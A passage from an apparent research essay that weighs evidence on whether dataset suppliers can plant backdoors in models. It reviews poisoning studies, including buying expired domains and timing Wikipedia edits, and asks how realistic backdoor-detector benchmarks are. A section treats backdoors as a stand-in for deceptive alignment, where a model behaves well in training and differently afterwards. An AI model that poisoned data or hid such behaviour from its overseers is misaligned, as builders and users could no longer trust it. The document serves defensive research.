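The comparison probably also makes the attack papers look more realistic than they are. If 20% of a project's data comes from the internet, 20% is the most that everyone on the internet could have altered together, and one attacker would normally control a small part of that. A firm that sells the builder a complete dataset, however, could easily alter 20% of it by itself.

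A builder who uses little outside data may still be vulnerable, because many attacks work with far less than 10% of the training data. Souly and colleagues' attack, for example, worked with 250 documents.

A builder can measure its own exposure instead of relying on a survey. *Mithridates* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2023) suggests that builders poison their own data with a deliberately easy-to-learn trigger that covers 5% to 10% of each input. The builder then looks for the smallest poisoning rate at which the model starts to learn this backdoor, called the resistance point. The builder has some reason for confidence if no outside party provides that much of the data. Otherwise, it can set a quota for each contributor or look for training settings that resist backdoors better. In the paper's experiments, such settings raised the resistance point by a factor of three to five, with only a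 slight loss of accuracy.

The method assumes that any realistic backdoor is harder to learn than the test one. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov argue that an attacker with a trigger as large as theirs wouldn't need a backdoor, because a patch of that size can fool an unpoisoned model. This makes sense for visible patches, but a faint pattern over the whole image, such as Yang and colleagues' checkerboard, might need fewer poisoned examples than their test trigger does. The resistance point is also a percentage. If a backdoor's success depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, a builder who later trains on ten times as much data would have to measure the resistance point again.

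### What happens when the test conditions become less ideal

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, tested how much backdoor results depend on convenient assumptions. In federated learning, many devices, called clients, each train a copy of the model on their own data and send the changes to a central server, which averages them into a shared model. The attacker has a training-control attacker's powers over some of the clients, and can alter the updates they send, but it has no power over the other clients.

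Chen and colleagues criticise earlier papers for assuming that 20% to 50% of clients are malicious and that the same attackers take part in every round. Servers normally pick clients at random. If a server picks 10 of 100 clients each round, an attacker must control around 70 clients to have at least four of them picked 99% of the time.

Another of their calculations underestimates the attacker. They put the chance of an attack lasting five rounds in a row at 0.001%, but this is the chance that the server picks one particular client all five times. An attacker with 10 clients needs the server to pick only one of them in each round, and the chance of that happening in all five rounds is about 13%.

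The experiments used 100 clients, of which between 1% and 10% were malicious. In the idealised version, all clients had similar data and equally good devices and connections. In the practical version, their data differed, some devices trained less, and some connections failed. Several attacks that worked almost perfectly on many datasets in the idealised version became erratic in the practical one.

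On Texas100, a set of hospital records, one attack stayed effective while three others did much worse. On a set of shopping records, an attack called DBA succeeded when malicious clients made up a certain share of the total, but accuracy on clean inputs collapsed at that same share, which the operator would have noticed. Adding more malicious clients did not always help the attacker. On CIFAR-10 and two text datasets, several attacks still had high success rates.

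The comparison supports the general point that idealised tests can exaggerate how reliable an attack is. It is less useful for estimating by how much, because the study is a preprint that shows most results only as graphs and leaves out many of the attack settings.

It also can't show how much less effective a dataset supplier's attack would be under practical conditions. A malicious client influences the model only in the rounds for which the server picks it. A supplier doesn't face this limit, because its photographs are in the dataset from the start and the builder normally goes through all of them on every pass. The supplier's difficulties are more like those in the tests by Schwarzschild and colleagues, where ordinary cropping and flipping, or a different network, made attacks fail.

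### Contributors and training firms

Papers that use the dataset setting often do so because it seems more realistic than a setting with a dishonest training firm. Dawson and colleagues argue that builders rarely outsource training, that a training firm would irreparably damage its reputation by planting a backdoor, and that an outsider could gain access to a builder's own training run only through a catastrophic security failure. An attacker who contributes data doesn't need access to the training process, because the builder has asked for contributions.

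The point about access is convincing. Anyone can upload a photograph to a public collection, but few people can enter a company's training system.

The claim about outsourcing is weaker, and Dawson and colleagues cite no evidence for it. Even if builders seldom hire a firm to train a custom model, almost half of the practitioners in the survey fine-tuned a model from a third party. They have to trust whoever trained it about as much as they would a hired firm. Builders who fine-tune through a provider's online service, as Souly and colleagues did with GPT-3.5, also leave the training to someone else.

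The argument about reputation applies just as well to a company that sells datasets or labels, since it would also lose its customers if they learned that it had planted a backdoor. Reputation restrains an anonymous contributor much less, and does little to restrain a dishonest employee or an intruder at either kind of company. The argument is therefore a good reason to worry more about anonymous contributors than about training firms, but it gives hardly any reason to think that a commercial dataset supplier is more likely to cheat than a commercial trainer.

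Dawson and colleagues also say that if there is an attacker, there must be at least two contributors, one honest and one malicious. But in the running example, a single supplier provides both the 49,500 genuine photographs and the 500 poisoned ones.

This defence needs several contributors. The builder records who provided each example and trains one model per contributor, using that contributor's labels and treating everyone else's photographs as unlabelled. The models then vote on each new input. If one contributor's false labels teach its model that a white square means "bird", the other models, which were trained without those labels, should outvote it.

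The test used five contributors, one to three of them malicious. Each malicious contributor provided 10% of the data, put a visible trigger on all of its images and gave them all the same false label. The table shows accuracy on clean images and on images with the trigger when one contributor was malicious.

| Dataset | Ordinary training, clean | Ordinary training, with trigger | One model per contributor, clean | One model per contributor, with trigger |
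|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.03% | 9.81% | 97.58% | 97.14% |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.28% | 12.29% | 93.40% | 93.41% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 93.50% | 0.48% | 98.06% | 97.59% |

The defence made the trigger almost harmless. Two of the scores on clean images also went up, but the defended models used different networks and training methods from the ordinary ones, so the defence may not have caused the improvement.

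With three malicious contributors out of five, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was still about 92.5% for every trigger. The honest contributors were outnumbered, but the three attackers wanted three different wrong answers, so two matching votes from the honest models could win. Three attackers who shared a trigger and a target would have three votes against two. One person could arrange this by opening three accounts, and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov mention fake accounts as a known problem for crowdsourced data.

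Other builders couldn't use the defence. With a single supplier, there is only one model, with no others to outvote it. If each supplier provides a different class, as in the work of Nguyen and colleagues, the model trained on the bird supplier's data has no examples labelled "truck". A dataset from millions of web pages has too many contributors to train a model for each, so the builder would have to combine them into groups and accept that an attacker might be in several.

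### Opportunities on the open web

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that an outsider could get altered examples into web datasets that people use. They point out that hundreds of earlier papers had assumed this was possible.

Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, so users have to download the images from the original sites, which may have changed since the maintainers made the list. Some of the sites' domain names have expired, and a new owner can put different images at the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues found that, for each dataset they priced, someone could buy control of at least 0.01% of the images for no more than $60 a year. In LAION-400M, which lists about 400 million images, 0.01% is around 40,000 images.

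Older datasets are easier to tamper with because more of their domains have expired. At most $1,000 would have bought control of at least 0.61% of FaceScrub, an older collection of faces, but only 0.05% of LAION-400M. Even a new dataset can be vulnerable: the same amount would have bought control of 0.1% of COYO-700M's images on the day it was released, because collecting them had taken nearly a year and some domains had expired in that time.

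People still download from old lists. Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each dataset and logged the requests without returning any images. They counted more than 800 downloads that a real attacker could have poisoned.

They also tested whether poisoning such a small share could do damage. In their own copy of LAION-400M, they replaced 1,000 images (0.00025% of the dataset) and trained a model to match images with text. In 60% of cases, the model then misclassified a chosen image as the attacker intended. In a second test, they tried to make a safety filter flag a harmless image as unsuitable, and succeeded more than 90% of the time. Both attacks targeted a single image rather than planting a backdoor, and the first test covered only ten classes.

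The attacker in this work has less control than a dataset supplier. Carlini and colleagues assume that the maintainers are honest and that the attacker can't change the captions or add addresses to the list. These limits matter less than they seem to, because an attacker who can't relabel a truck image as a "bird" can look for an address whose caption already mentions a bird and put the truck image there.

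An attacker could also tamper with training data by editing Wikipedia. Many training datasets use snapshots of the encyclopedia that appear twice a month. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but an edit made just before an article is copied stays in that snapshot even after the live page is corrected. Articles are copied in a predictable order, so the attacker could work out when to make the edit. Carlini and colleagues recommend copying articles in random order, or waiting long enough for volunteers to make corrections before including new edits.

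For the image lists, they recommend that maintainers publish a hash of each image, and they report that six of the datasets adopted this approach after they warned the maintainers. Three datasets that appeared after the paper's first release still had no hashes. A builder who enforces hashes also loses some good data, because an image no longer matches its hash after a harmless change, such as a website resizing it.

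This is strong evidence that strangers can become suppliers without the builder's knowledge. It is less relevant to a firm that sells a finished dataset, because that firm already has the files and can change them without buying a domain. It is still uncertain whether the firm, or somebody inside it, would want to change them.

### Reported cases

People poison training data for several reasons, most of them unrelated to supplier backdoors, so a poisoning incident is not by itself proof of the supplier threat.

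| Kind of tampering | Who does it | What they want | Relation to the builder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's backdoor | A data provider or labelling firm, or one of its staff | Hidden behaviour that a trigger activates | The builder chose to use their data |
| Protest poisoning | Artists and other critics of AI companies | Models that work worse, or an end to scraping | The builder collects their work, often against their wishes |
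| Propaganda aimed at crawlers | A political or commercial campaign | Models that repeat its claims to everyone | The builder collects its pages without knowing the purpose |
| Compromised repository | An intruder | Anything, including a backdoor | The builder trusts the repository's honest owner |

Protest poisoning is the most open of these. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes people who want to fill the web with misleading material, and artists who use a tool called Nightshade to alter their images so that models learn the wrong things from them. The article names no commercial model damaged by these efforts, and it notes that AI companies filter and clean their data. Even if protesters made a model worse for everyone, that would be closer to indiscriminate poisoning than to a backdoor, and it would not show that a supplier could plant a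 backdoor unnoticed.

Propagandists don't need a trigger either, because they would want a chatbot to repeat their claims whenever someone asks about the subject. An intruder can plant a backdoor in a compromised repository, but that is a failure to keep intruders out, and a hash or signature from the owner may be enough to reveal the tampering.

None of the works in this section documents a supplier who deliberately planted a backdoor in a customer's model. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov wrote in 2023 that there were no publicly known backdoor attacks on production models. Carlini and colleagues knew of no real poisoning of web-scale datasets. Grosse and colleagues mention that their earlier survey reported cases of poisoning in practice, but they don't say whether a supplier was responsible or a backdoor was involved.

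Carlini and colleagues also searched for attacks by looking for domains that had changed hands and now returned different images. In CC-3M, a smaller dataset for which they had the original images, they looked for visible changes and found one such domain, but its new owner was only showing advertisements. In LAION-400M, they found no sign of an attack, but about 175 million images had changed, and they could examine only a few thousand of the 5.6 million domains.

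The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that suppliers are honest. Ordinary tests don't reveal a backdoor, and a builder who finds false labels may blame carelessness. An attacker may also wait years before using the trigger, and a company that finds real tampering may prefer to keep quiet about it. Suppose that suppliers have backdoored n models, and that each case has a probability q of becoming public, independently of the others. Then

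$$P(\text{no public cases}) = (1-q)^n$$

Let q be the chance that a backdoored model is found and publicly reported. If q is 1%, there is about a 61% chance that fifty backdoored models would produce no public case. If q is 10%, that chance falls to about 0.5%. The lack of public cases is evidence that attacks are rare only if someone would probably have found and reported them, and nobody has a good estimate of q.

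The absence of reported attacks by suppliers could also mean that none have happened. Attackers usually take the easiest route, and an adversarial patch requires no access to the training data. A supplier would also risk its business on a backdoor that might not survive the builder's training.

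## Does this setting make a backdoor evaluation realistic?

Researchers who test backdoor detectors often point to poisoned training data as the reason their tests matter. The argument has four steps:

1. Researchers can measure a detector only on models with a hidden fault that they already know about. Otherwise they couldn't tell a missed fault from a healthy model.
2. Backdoored models meet this need, because the researchers choose the trigger and the behaviour themselves.
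3. A dataset supplier could plausibly cause the same kind of fault in a real model.
4. A detector that does well on the test models should therefore be useful in practice.

The experiments in earlier sections mostly support step 3, although nobody has documented a supplier doing it. Step 4 needs further support, because even if suppliers are a real danger, the test could be a poor guide if it gives the attacker or defender powers they wouldn't have when a supplier poisons a builder's data.

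"Useful in practice" is also ambiguous, since it can mean catching a backdoor that an attacker planted or catching harmful behaviour that arose in training without an attacker. Keenan and colleagues hope for both. They call backdoors a "tractable model organism", a simple system that researchers study in place of the one they care about, as biologists study fruit flies. They say a substitute is needed because researchers can't reliably obtain models that have come to reason deceptively or abnormally by themselves.

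The supplier scenario supports only the claim about planted backdoors. Whether backdoored models are also good stand-ins for faults that nobody planted depends on whether the two kinds of fault look alike inside a model, not on how common dishonest suppliers are. If such suppliers were common, a detector of their backdoors would be valuable, but it might still miss every fault that arose without them.

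### Backdoors as stand-ins for faults nobody planted

The case for using backdoors as stand-ins rests on their resemblance to deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system would behave well in training so that it could behave uncooperatively later. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), sets out this comparison, which is part of why ARC studies backdoors. In a talk of the same title, Hilton (2024) explains that common training methods improve a model's average behaviour on the kinds of input it meets in training, but guarantee little about the worst case. A system that could tell when training had ended might then start to behave differently.

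In this analogy, a sign that training is over corresponds to the white square. Someone who tests the model without that sign sees nothing wrong, just as a builder who tests on clean photographs doesn't see the backdoor. ARC acknowledges that its theoretical results apply to deceptive alignment only as far as the analogy holds.

Some backdoor-like faults arise without an attacker. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models that misbehave only in certain contexts, and compares this to a backdoor learned incidentally from training data. Common measures against misbehaviour can leave a model in this state, because they suppress the misbehaviour in general but not in those contexts. Since these are real trained models, they are better evidence than the analogy alone that planted backdoors can stand in for faults that arise without an attacker. A more direct test would be to take detectors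 that do well on planted backdoors and run them on models like these.

*Curved Inference II* (2026) objects that planted triggers make detection too easy. When researchers train a model to react to a two-way switch, such as whether a prompt gives the year as 2023 or 2024, its internal states for the two years tend to fall on opposite sides of a simple boundary. A linear probe, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the numbers in those states, can easily find that boundary. The paper argues that deceptive behaviour that develops gradually from context is unlikely to separate so neatly, so it recommends tests with long conversations.

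The language-model experiments by Keenan and colleagues partly bear this out. They measured detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen triggered input as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. When the trigger was a fixed tag and the model had learned it well, four detectors that rely on internal states scored between 0.943 and 0.972. When the trigger was a biography of a software engineer, they scored between 0.454 and 0.761. Keenan and colleagues' own detector, which doesn't use internal states, scored 1.000 on the tag and 0.982 on the biography.

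The objection therefore seems right for detectors that look for a boundary in internal states, but weaker for other kinds. However, the biography was also a planted trigger, and the model responded to it with the same hostile sentence every time. Deception that arose naturally would probably be less uniform.

Another objection is that probes may miss a model that isn't lying. According to *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026), the successes of probes so far depend on the model lying, so that its output conflicts with something it represents internally as true. If training had led a model to represent its harmful answers as correct, a probe would have no such conflict to detect.

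Backdoors are similarly limited as stand-ins. A backdoored model behaves in two ways, and a detector can compare them. But a model that gives everyone the same bad advice about a subject has no normal behaviour on that subject for the detector to compare against.

Keenan and colleagues avoid the premise about lying, because their method tests only whether an input depends on the model's parameters in the same way as trusted inputs do. They also tried it on faults other than backdoors and describe the evidence as preliminary. The method's advantage on planted backdoors didn't carry over to a standard test with CIFAR-10, where the task was to spot images from a different but similar dataset. Two versions of the method had AUROCs of 85.2% and 86.5%, while a simple nearest-neighbour method had 90.6%.

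A planted backdoor shows that a model can have a behaviour that ordinary tests miss. Because researchers plant the backdoor deliberately, they can't use it to measure how likely training is to produce such a behaviour by accident, even if it exactly resembles a natural fault.

### Matching a test to the supplier's attack

For a test to represent an attack by a dataset supplier, its conditions should be close to the ones that a supplier and a builder would face. Six questions cover most of this:

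- **Who trained the model?** With a supplier, it is the builder, who trains honestly.
- **Who chose the training settings?** The builder did, without knowing the trigger.
- **How much of the data is poisoned?** It can be no more than the supplier's own share.
- **Does the defender hold the training data?** The builder does.
- **Does the defender have a trusted set or a clean reference model?** A builder who got everything from one supplier may have neither.
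- **What does the defender know about the trigger?** The builder knows nothing about it.

In every experiment, the researchers made the models themselves or took them from other researchers, so "who trained the model" means who would have trained it in the situation the test is meant to represent.

The answer differs considerably across three evaluations. Keenan and colleagues tested a detector for someone who receives a finished model. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) released about 800 backdoored language models for testing whether a defender can work out the trigger. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2024) used a small text classifier to test whether three detectors still worked when the attacker trained the model in an unusual way. Its models are now old, but the problem it found with benchmarks is still relevant.

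| Question | A builder with a supplier's data | Keenan and colleagues | Hughes and colleagues | Yan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who trained the model? | The builder | Someone else; the defender receives the finished model | Someone else, or another part of the same organisation | The attacker |
| Who chose the settings? | The builder | The makers of a public benchmark for images; the researchers for text | The researchers | The attacker |
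| Poisoning rate | Limited by the supplier's share | Images: 5% in the main test, 0.1% to 10% overall; text: 20% or 50% | 1%, 5% or 10%, mostly 10% | 3% or 0.5% |
| Training data? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Trusted set or clean model? | Perhaps neither | Trusted set | Neither, only prompts that test for the suspected behaviour | Clean labelled examples of the task |
| Knowledge of the trigger | None | None | None, but the defender knows what the backdoor does | None, but the defender can try each possible target label |

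None of the three fully matches the supplier's case. All of them withhold the training data, which the builder would have. They differ most in how much other help they give the defender to compensate.

### How the test models acquire their backdoors

Yan and colleagues examined detectors that had scored well on a standard collection of 140 sentiment classifiers, half of them backdoored. The detectors caught 69% to 81% of the backdoored models and correctly passed 83% to 100% of the clean ones. But the makers of such collections choose training settings from a narrow, typical range.

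Yan and colleagues trained new classifiers on two tasks, sentiment and hate speech, with a rare word, a sentence or an unusual sentence structure as the trigger. Across three detectors, untypical training made the backdoor harder to detect than typical training did in 12 of 18 comparisons. In the most extreme case, the share of backdoored models that a detector caught fell from 100% to 0%. Another detector caught almost none of the backdoored sentiment classifiers even with typical training, a weakness that was not visible in the overall benchmark score.

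A dataset supplier couldn't carry out this attack, because the builder chooses the training settings. In some runs the researchers also stopped training as soon as the trigger worked 70% of the time, which a builder couldn't do without knowing the trigger. The result still matters to builders, who may use settings outside the benchmark's range for their own reasons. They couldn't judge from a detector's score on typical models how well it works on theirs.

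Keenan and colleagues tested image backdoors on trained networks from *BackdoorBench* without changing them. This kept them from adjusting the backdoors to suit their own detector, but it also meant accepting the benchmark's faults. They couldn't reproduce its listed success rates for the *BadNets* attack, so they left that attack out, and the main results don't cover the attack most like the white square.

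They summarised each defence with a score called the defence effectiveness rating, or DER:

$$\text{DER} = \frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_{\text{ASR}}) - \max(0,\ \Delta_{\text{CA}}) + 1}{2}$$

The first Δ is how far the defence lowers the attack success rate, and the second is how far it lowers clean accuracy. A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5. In the running example, a defence that cut the attack success rate from 99% to 9% and clean accuracy from 93% to 89% would score (0.90 − 0.04 + 1) / 2 = 0.93.

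At a poisoning rate of 5%, which is 2,500 images in CIFAR-10, the detector's average DER was 0.93 across 25 combinations of attack and dataset. The best of seven other defences averaged 0.83. At 0.1%, or 50 images, the detector averaged 0.63 and the best of the others 0.59. A version of the detector that could examine all the test inputs together averaged 0.97 at 5% and 0.70 at 0.1%.

The fall in DER at 0.1% poisoning could mean that the detector misses triggered inputs, or that the backdoor hardly worked in the first place. Only the first should worry a builder, since a supplier would like to poison as little as possible. If a trigger succeeded only 26% of the time before the defence, even a perfect defence would score just 0.63, so the average DER doesn't show which explanation is right.

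The poisoning rates in tests on language models look too high for a supplier who provides a small part of the data. Keenan and colleagues poisoned one in five training examples in most of their tests, and most of the *ToxScreen* models had a rate of 10%. These rates are less unrealistic as numbers of examples. With 1,000 clean examples in a fine-tuning set, a supplier would need to add about 111 poisoned ones to reach 10%, and about 10 to reach 1%.

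Since the fine-tuning backdoors of Souly and colleagues depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples, a supplier could plausibly provide as many as the *ToxScreen* models were trained on. In a real project, those examples might make up 0.1% of the data instead of 10%. That difference matters a great deal for a reviewer who reads the data, though it may not matter much for detectors that look only at the finished model.

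The backdoors in *ToxScreen* worked unevenly. Hughes and colleagues report the strongest backdoor for each kind of behaviour in each of six models, which range from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Backdoors that made a model call harmful requests safe worked between 15% and 100% of the time. Those that made its answers strongly negative worked 71% to 85% of the time in four models, but only 5% and 8% in the other two.

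Some of the models also misbehaved without the trigger. The backdoor meant to stop Gemma-3-12B from refusing harmful requests worked 79% of the time with the trigger, but the model also complied with 45% of such requests without it. A builder who ran an ordinary safety test would probably not release that model. In a blog post about the project, Hughes, Xing and colleagues say that simple poisoning methods often damage models so badly that they can't be deployed. A realistic test should leave such models out, or at least report them separately, because the builder wouldn't need a backdoor detector to reject them.

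### What the defender has to work with

The detector by Keenan and colleagues starts from the finished parameters and makes a long series of small random changes to them, up to 2,000 for the image networks. After each change it records the loss on every trusted input and every test input. A clean photograph of a bird depends on much the same parameters as other photographs of birds, so their losses tend to rise and fall together. The loss on a photograph with a trigger follows a different course. In its simplest form, the score of a test input x is

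$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\operatorname{corr}\big(\ell_{z_i},\ \ell_x\big)$$

where z₁ to zₙ are the trusted inputs and each ℓ is the series of losses for one input. A low score is suspicious. The builder doesn't know the right label for a customer's photograph, so the method computes the loss against the model's own answer.

For CIFAR-10, the researchers gave the detector 2,500 trusted images for the comparison and another 2,500 clean images to guide the random changes. A builder who got every photograph from one supplier has neither set. The builder could label some images independently, and might not need many. In one test, a version of the method that compares inputs class by class had an AUROC of 0.988 with only 50 trusted images, though it still had the other clean set.

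Such a builder might also be able to use photographs from the supplier. Keenan and colleagues put triggered images into the trusted set. With the simple average above, AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.979 when 1% of the set was contaminated, and to 0.931 at 5%. The class-by-class version fell further, from 0.997 to 0.878 at 5%. In the running example, a random sample the builder set aside before training would be about 1% poisoned. These results suggest the detector could work without a trusted set, but the test covered one attack on one dataset, and the images that guided the random changes stayed clean.

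The published scores also assume information that no builder would have. A detector scores each input and rejects those below a cut-off. To calculate DER, the researchers picked the cut-off that gave each detector its best result, which required knowing which inputs carried the trigger. For practical use, they suggest a cut-off that rejects, say, 5% of the trusted inputs. The AUROC figures don't depend on a cut-off, but they leave out inputs on which the backdoor failed or the model misbehaved without the trigger.

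The defender in *ToxScreen* has no trusted set but knows what the backdoor does. Hughes and colleagues argue that searching for a backdoor is impossible without this knowledge, because a normal language model already contains countless behaviours that depend on a phrase. For example, a model answers in Spanish if the prompt begins by asking it to, and the mechanism alone doesn't distinguish this harmless behaviour from a backdoor. The argument is convincing for language models but matters less for the photograph classifier, because a builder who doesn't know the attacker's target can check all ten classes in turn.

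The simplest method tested was a look-up. It inserted each of about 24,000 random tokens, plus the planted trigger, into about 150 prompts and ranked them by how often they produced the suspected behaviour. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. Three methods that use the model's gradients to construct a trigger never recovered the planted one, but they found other strings that made the model misbehave.

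The trigger doesn't always stand out, even when it ranks first. In one of the 14 tests, 97% of the random candidates also produced the wrong answer, so anyone who saw the full list would have no reason to pick out the trigger. In other tests, many ordinary tokens worked better than the trigger, which ranked 23rd in one case and 345th in another. Hughes and colleagues suggest that a defender should be suspicious of a model that so many strings can disrupt, even without finding the trigger. This seems sensible, but the defender still wouldn't know whether somebody tampered with the data or the fine-tuning went badly.

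The researchers also put the trigger on the list of candidates and inserted each candidate at the position used in training. A real defender could scan a model's whole vocabulary, which would include any single-token trigger but not one made of several words. This test is better evidence that a defender can recognise a trigger on a list than that they can find one without such a list.

In one group of *ToxScreen* models, the backdoor makes the model negative about a particular person whenever a prompt concerns him, so there is no inserted phrase to find. The strongest version worked between 55% and 100% of the time across the six models. A defender who already suspects that this person is the target can ask the model about him. Otherwise, the trigger could be any person.

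Some detection methods use a clean reference model instead. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who distributes a finished model. The researchers gave the same triggered prompts to a backdoored model and its clean original, then looked for the internal features whose activity differed most. Five features recurred in at least two of the three backdoors used for the search. Suppressing one of these features fully blocked a different backdoor, which made the model refuse requests, and lowered the success rate of another by 81%. It had little or no effect on two more.

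Comparing the models in this way requires the trigger, which a builder doesn't have. But a builder that fine-tunes a public model on a supplier's data has the original model, and could plant its own backdoor in a copy. If the same features recur, as Mahmoud and colleagues found for several backdoors, the builder could watch for them in the model it trained on the supplier's data. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't design their experiments around a supplier, but this part of their method might suit that setting.

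### The missing training data

A builder who buys 50,000 photographs still has them after training, so they can screen the photographs and retrain the model. But in all three evaluations in the table, the defender has the model but not its training data.

A method that succeeds without the data should also be available to the builder, who has the data, as long as the builder has whatever else the method needs. But a method's failure without the data can't show that a supplier's backdoor would go unnoticed. A detector may find nothing in the model's parameters while the builder finds the white squares by looking through the photographs labelled "bird".

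Hughes and colleagues give two reasons for withholding the training data from the defender. They say that checking the data for backdoors is easy, so an attacker would try to hide the poisoning, for example by deleting the poisoned examples after training. They also say that the defender may not work for the organisation that trained the model.

A dataset supplier can't delete files from the builder's computers after delivery, but an insider or intruder could. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* lists foreign powers with advanced hacking skills, employees of AI companies and misaligned AI systems as possible attackers. In *Insider Training*, Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues (2025) consider internal attackers the most capable threat because they have direct access to the datasets. These threats are good reasons to test defenders without the data,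 but not to think that the attacker is a dataset supplier.

Checking the data isn't always easy, either. In tests by Alex and colleagues, for instance, screening with spectral signatures barely reduced the success of a four-pixel patch. If screening worked as well as Hughes and colleagues assume, a supplier's backdoor would seldom get into a model, and there would be little need to simulate one.

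A stronger reply is that the defender may be someone other than the model's builder. Suppose a supplier poisons a dataset, an honest builder trains a model on it and publishes the model, and a third company downloads it without ever seeing the photographs. Nearly half of the practitioners surveyed by Grosse and colleagues fine-tune models from third parties, so this kind of defender is common. An outside auditor who inspects a company's model for hidden loyalties may be in the same position. A test that gives the defender only the finished model suits both cases well, and the supplier is still the original attacker.

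However, the third company usually can't tell whether the builder was honest, so it has to allow for an attacker who controlled training. A test that covers only poisoned data leaves out some of the attacks this company should worry about. Keenan and colleagues trained one of the language-model backdoors they tested with extra terms in the loss, which goes beyond poisoning data. That backdoor belongs in a test for the third company, but not in one for a builder who trained the model itself.

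An auditor may also have more than the weights, since a company that commissions an audit could hand over the training data or train a small clean model for comparison. Assuming that the defender has only the weights fits an outsider who downloads a public model better than it fits an invited auditor. A paper about either one would do better to describe that defender's situation than to refer to third-party data in general.

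The tests closest to the builder's situation have the defender train on the poisoned dataset without a trusted set. Zhu and colleagues and Pu and colleagues, whose defences appear in an earlier section, both ran such tests.

### What the field usually tests

*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviews 183 papers on backdoor defences, nearly all from nine leading AI and security conferences between 2018 and 2025. Nearly 60% of the defences work on a model after training, and 33% work during training. Less than 5% either work on the data before training or combine stages. The field has thus paid least attention to the stage before training, where a supplier's builder has an advantage over everyone else.

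The review recommends more work on the earlier stages and criticises methods that need clean training data, which many users of published models don't have. Yet every threat model it describes assumes that the defender has a clean test set and a trusted set, an assumption the review calls standard in the literature. A builder who depends on a single supplier should check that this assumption holds for them before relying on published results.

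The datasets were mostly small. More than 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST's handwritten digits or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on ImageNet-1K, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The most common attacks were *BadNets* and the blended patterns of Chen and colleagues from 2017, and the newest of the five most common attacks is from 2021. Papers rarely tested clean-label poisoning. About 58% considered an attacker who knows the defence, although the review's introduction says such tests almost never happen.

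The most common poisoning rates were 1% and 5%. About 5% of the papers used 0.5%, and 10% used 20%. But a clean-label supplier who poisons only one class of CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of equal size, can't exceed 1% even by altering every image in that class. In ImageNet-1K the limit is about 0.1%. A defence tested only at 5% might therefore never have been tested at a rate such a supplier could achieve.

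Many papers also leave out information a builder would want before using a defence. About 48% of papers at AI conferences and 39% at security conferences report clean accuracy. Most papers don't discuss how the defence affects a model that has no backdoor.

Abad and colleagues also ran more than 3,000 experiments, with five attacks, four kinds of network and poisoning rates from 0.5% to 20%. Results depended heavily on the dataset, much as Schwarzschild and colleagues had found for attacks. Several defences kept accuracy high and the attack success rate low on MNIST, but on harder images they either left the backdoor in place or made the model useless.

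They also found that a defence that works in hard conditions can fail in easy ones. The simple *BadNets* attack still succeeded 93.8% of the time against one defence, which groups training examples by whether a model can learn them together. This matters for the benchmark by Hughes and colleagues, who concede that its backdoors are unrealistic "in a lot of ways" but argue that a defence that fails on simple backdoors will probably fail on sophisticated ones. That may often be true, but a defence can also fail on a simple backdoor because it relies on a property that only other backdoors have, so it is safer to test both kinds.

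On ImageNet-1K, only one defence in the review's experiments worked well with every network. Metasift, which examines the dataset before training, kept the attack success rate at 1% or less and clean accuracy between roughly 66% and 80%. On CIFAR-100, however, it stopped a clean-label attack only by reducing clean accuracy to single digits. Still, the best result on the largest dataset came from a method that needs the supplier's files, which a builder may have but a defender with only the finished model does not.
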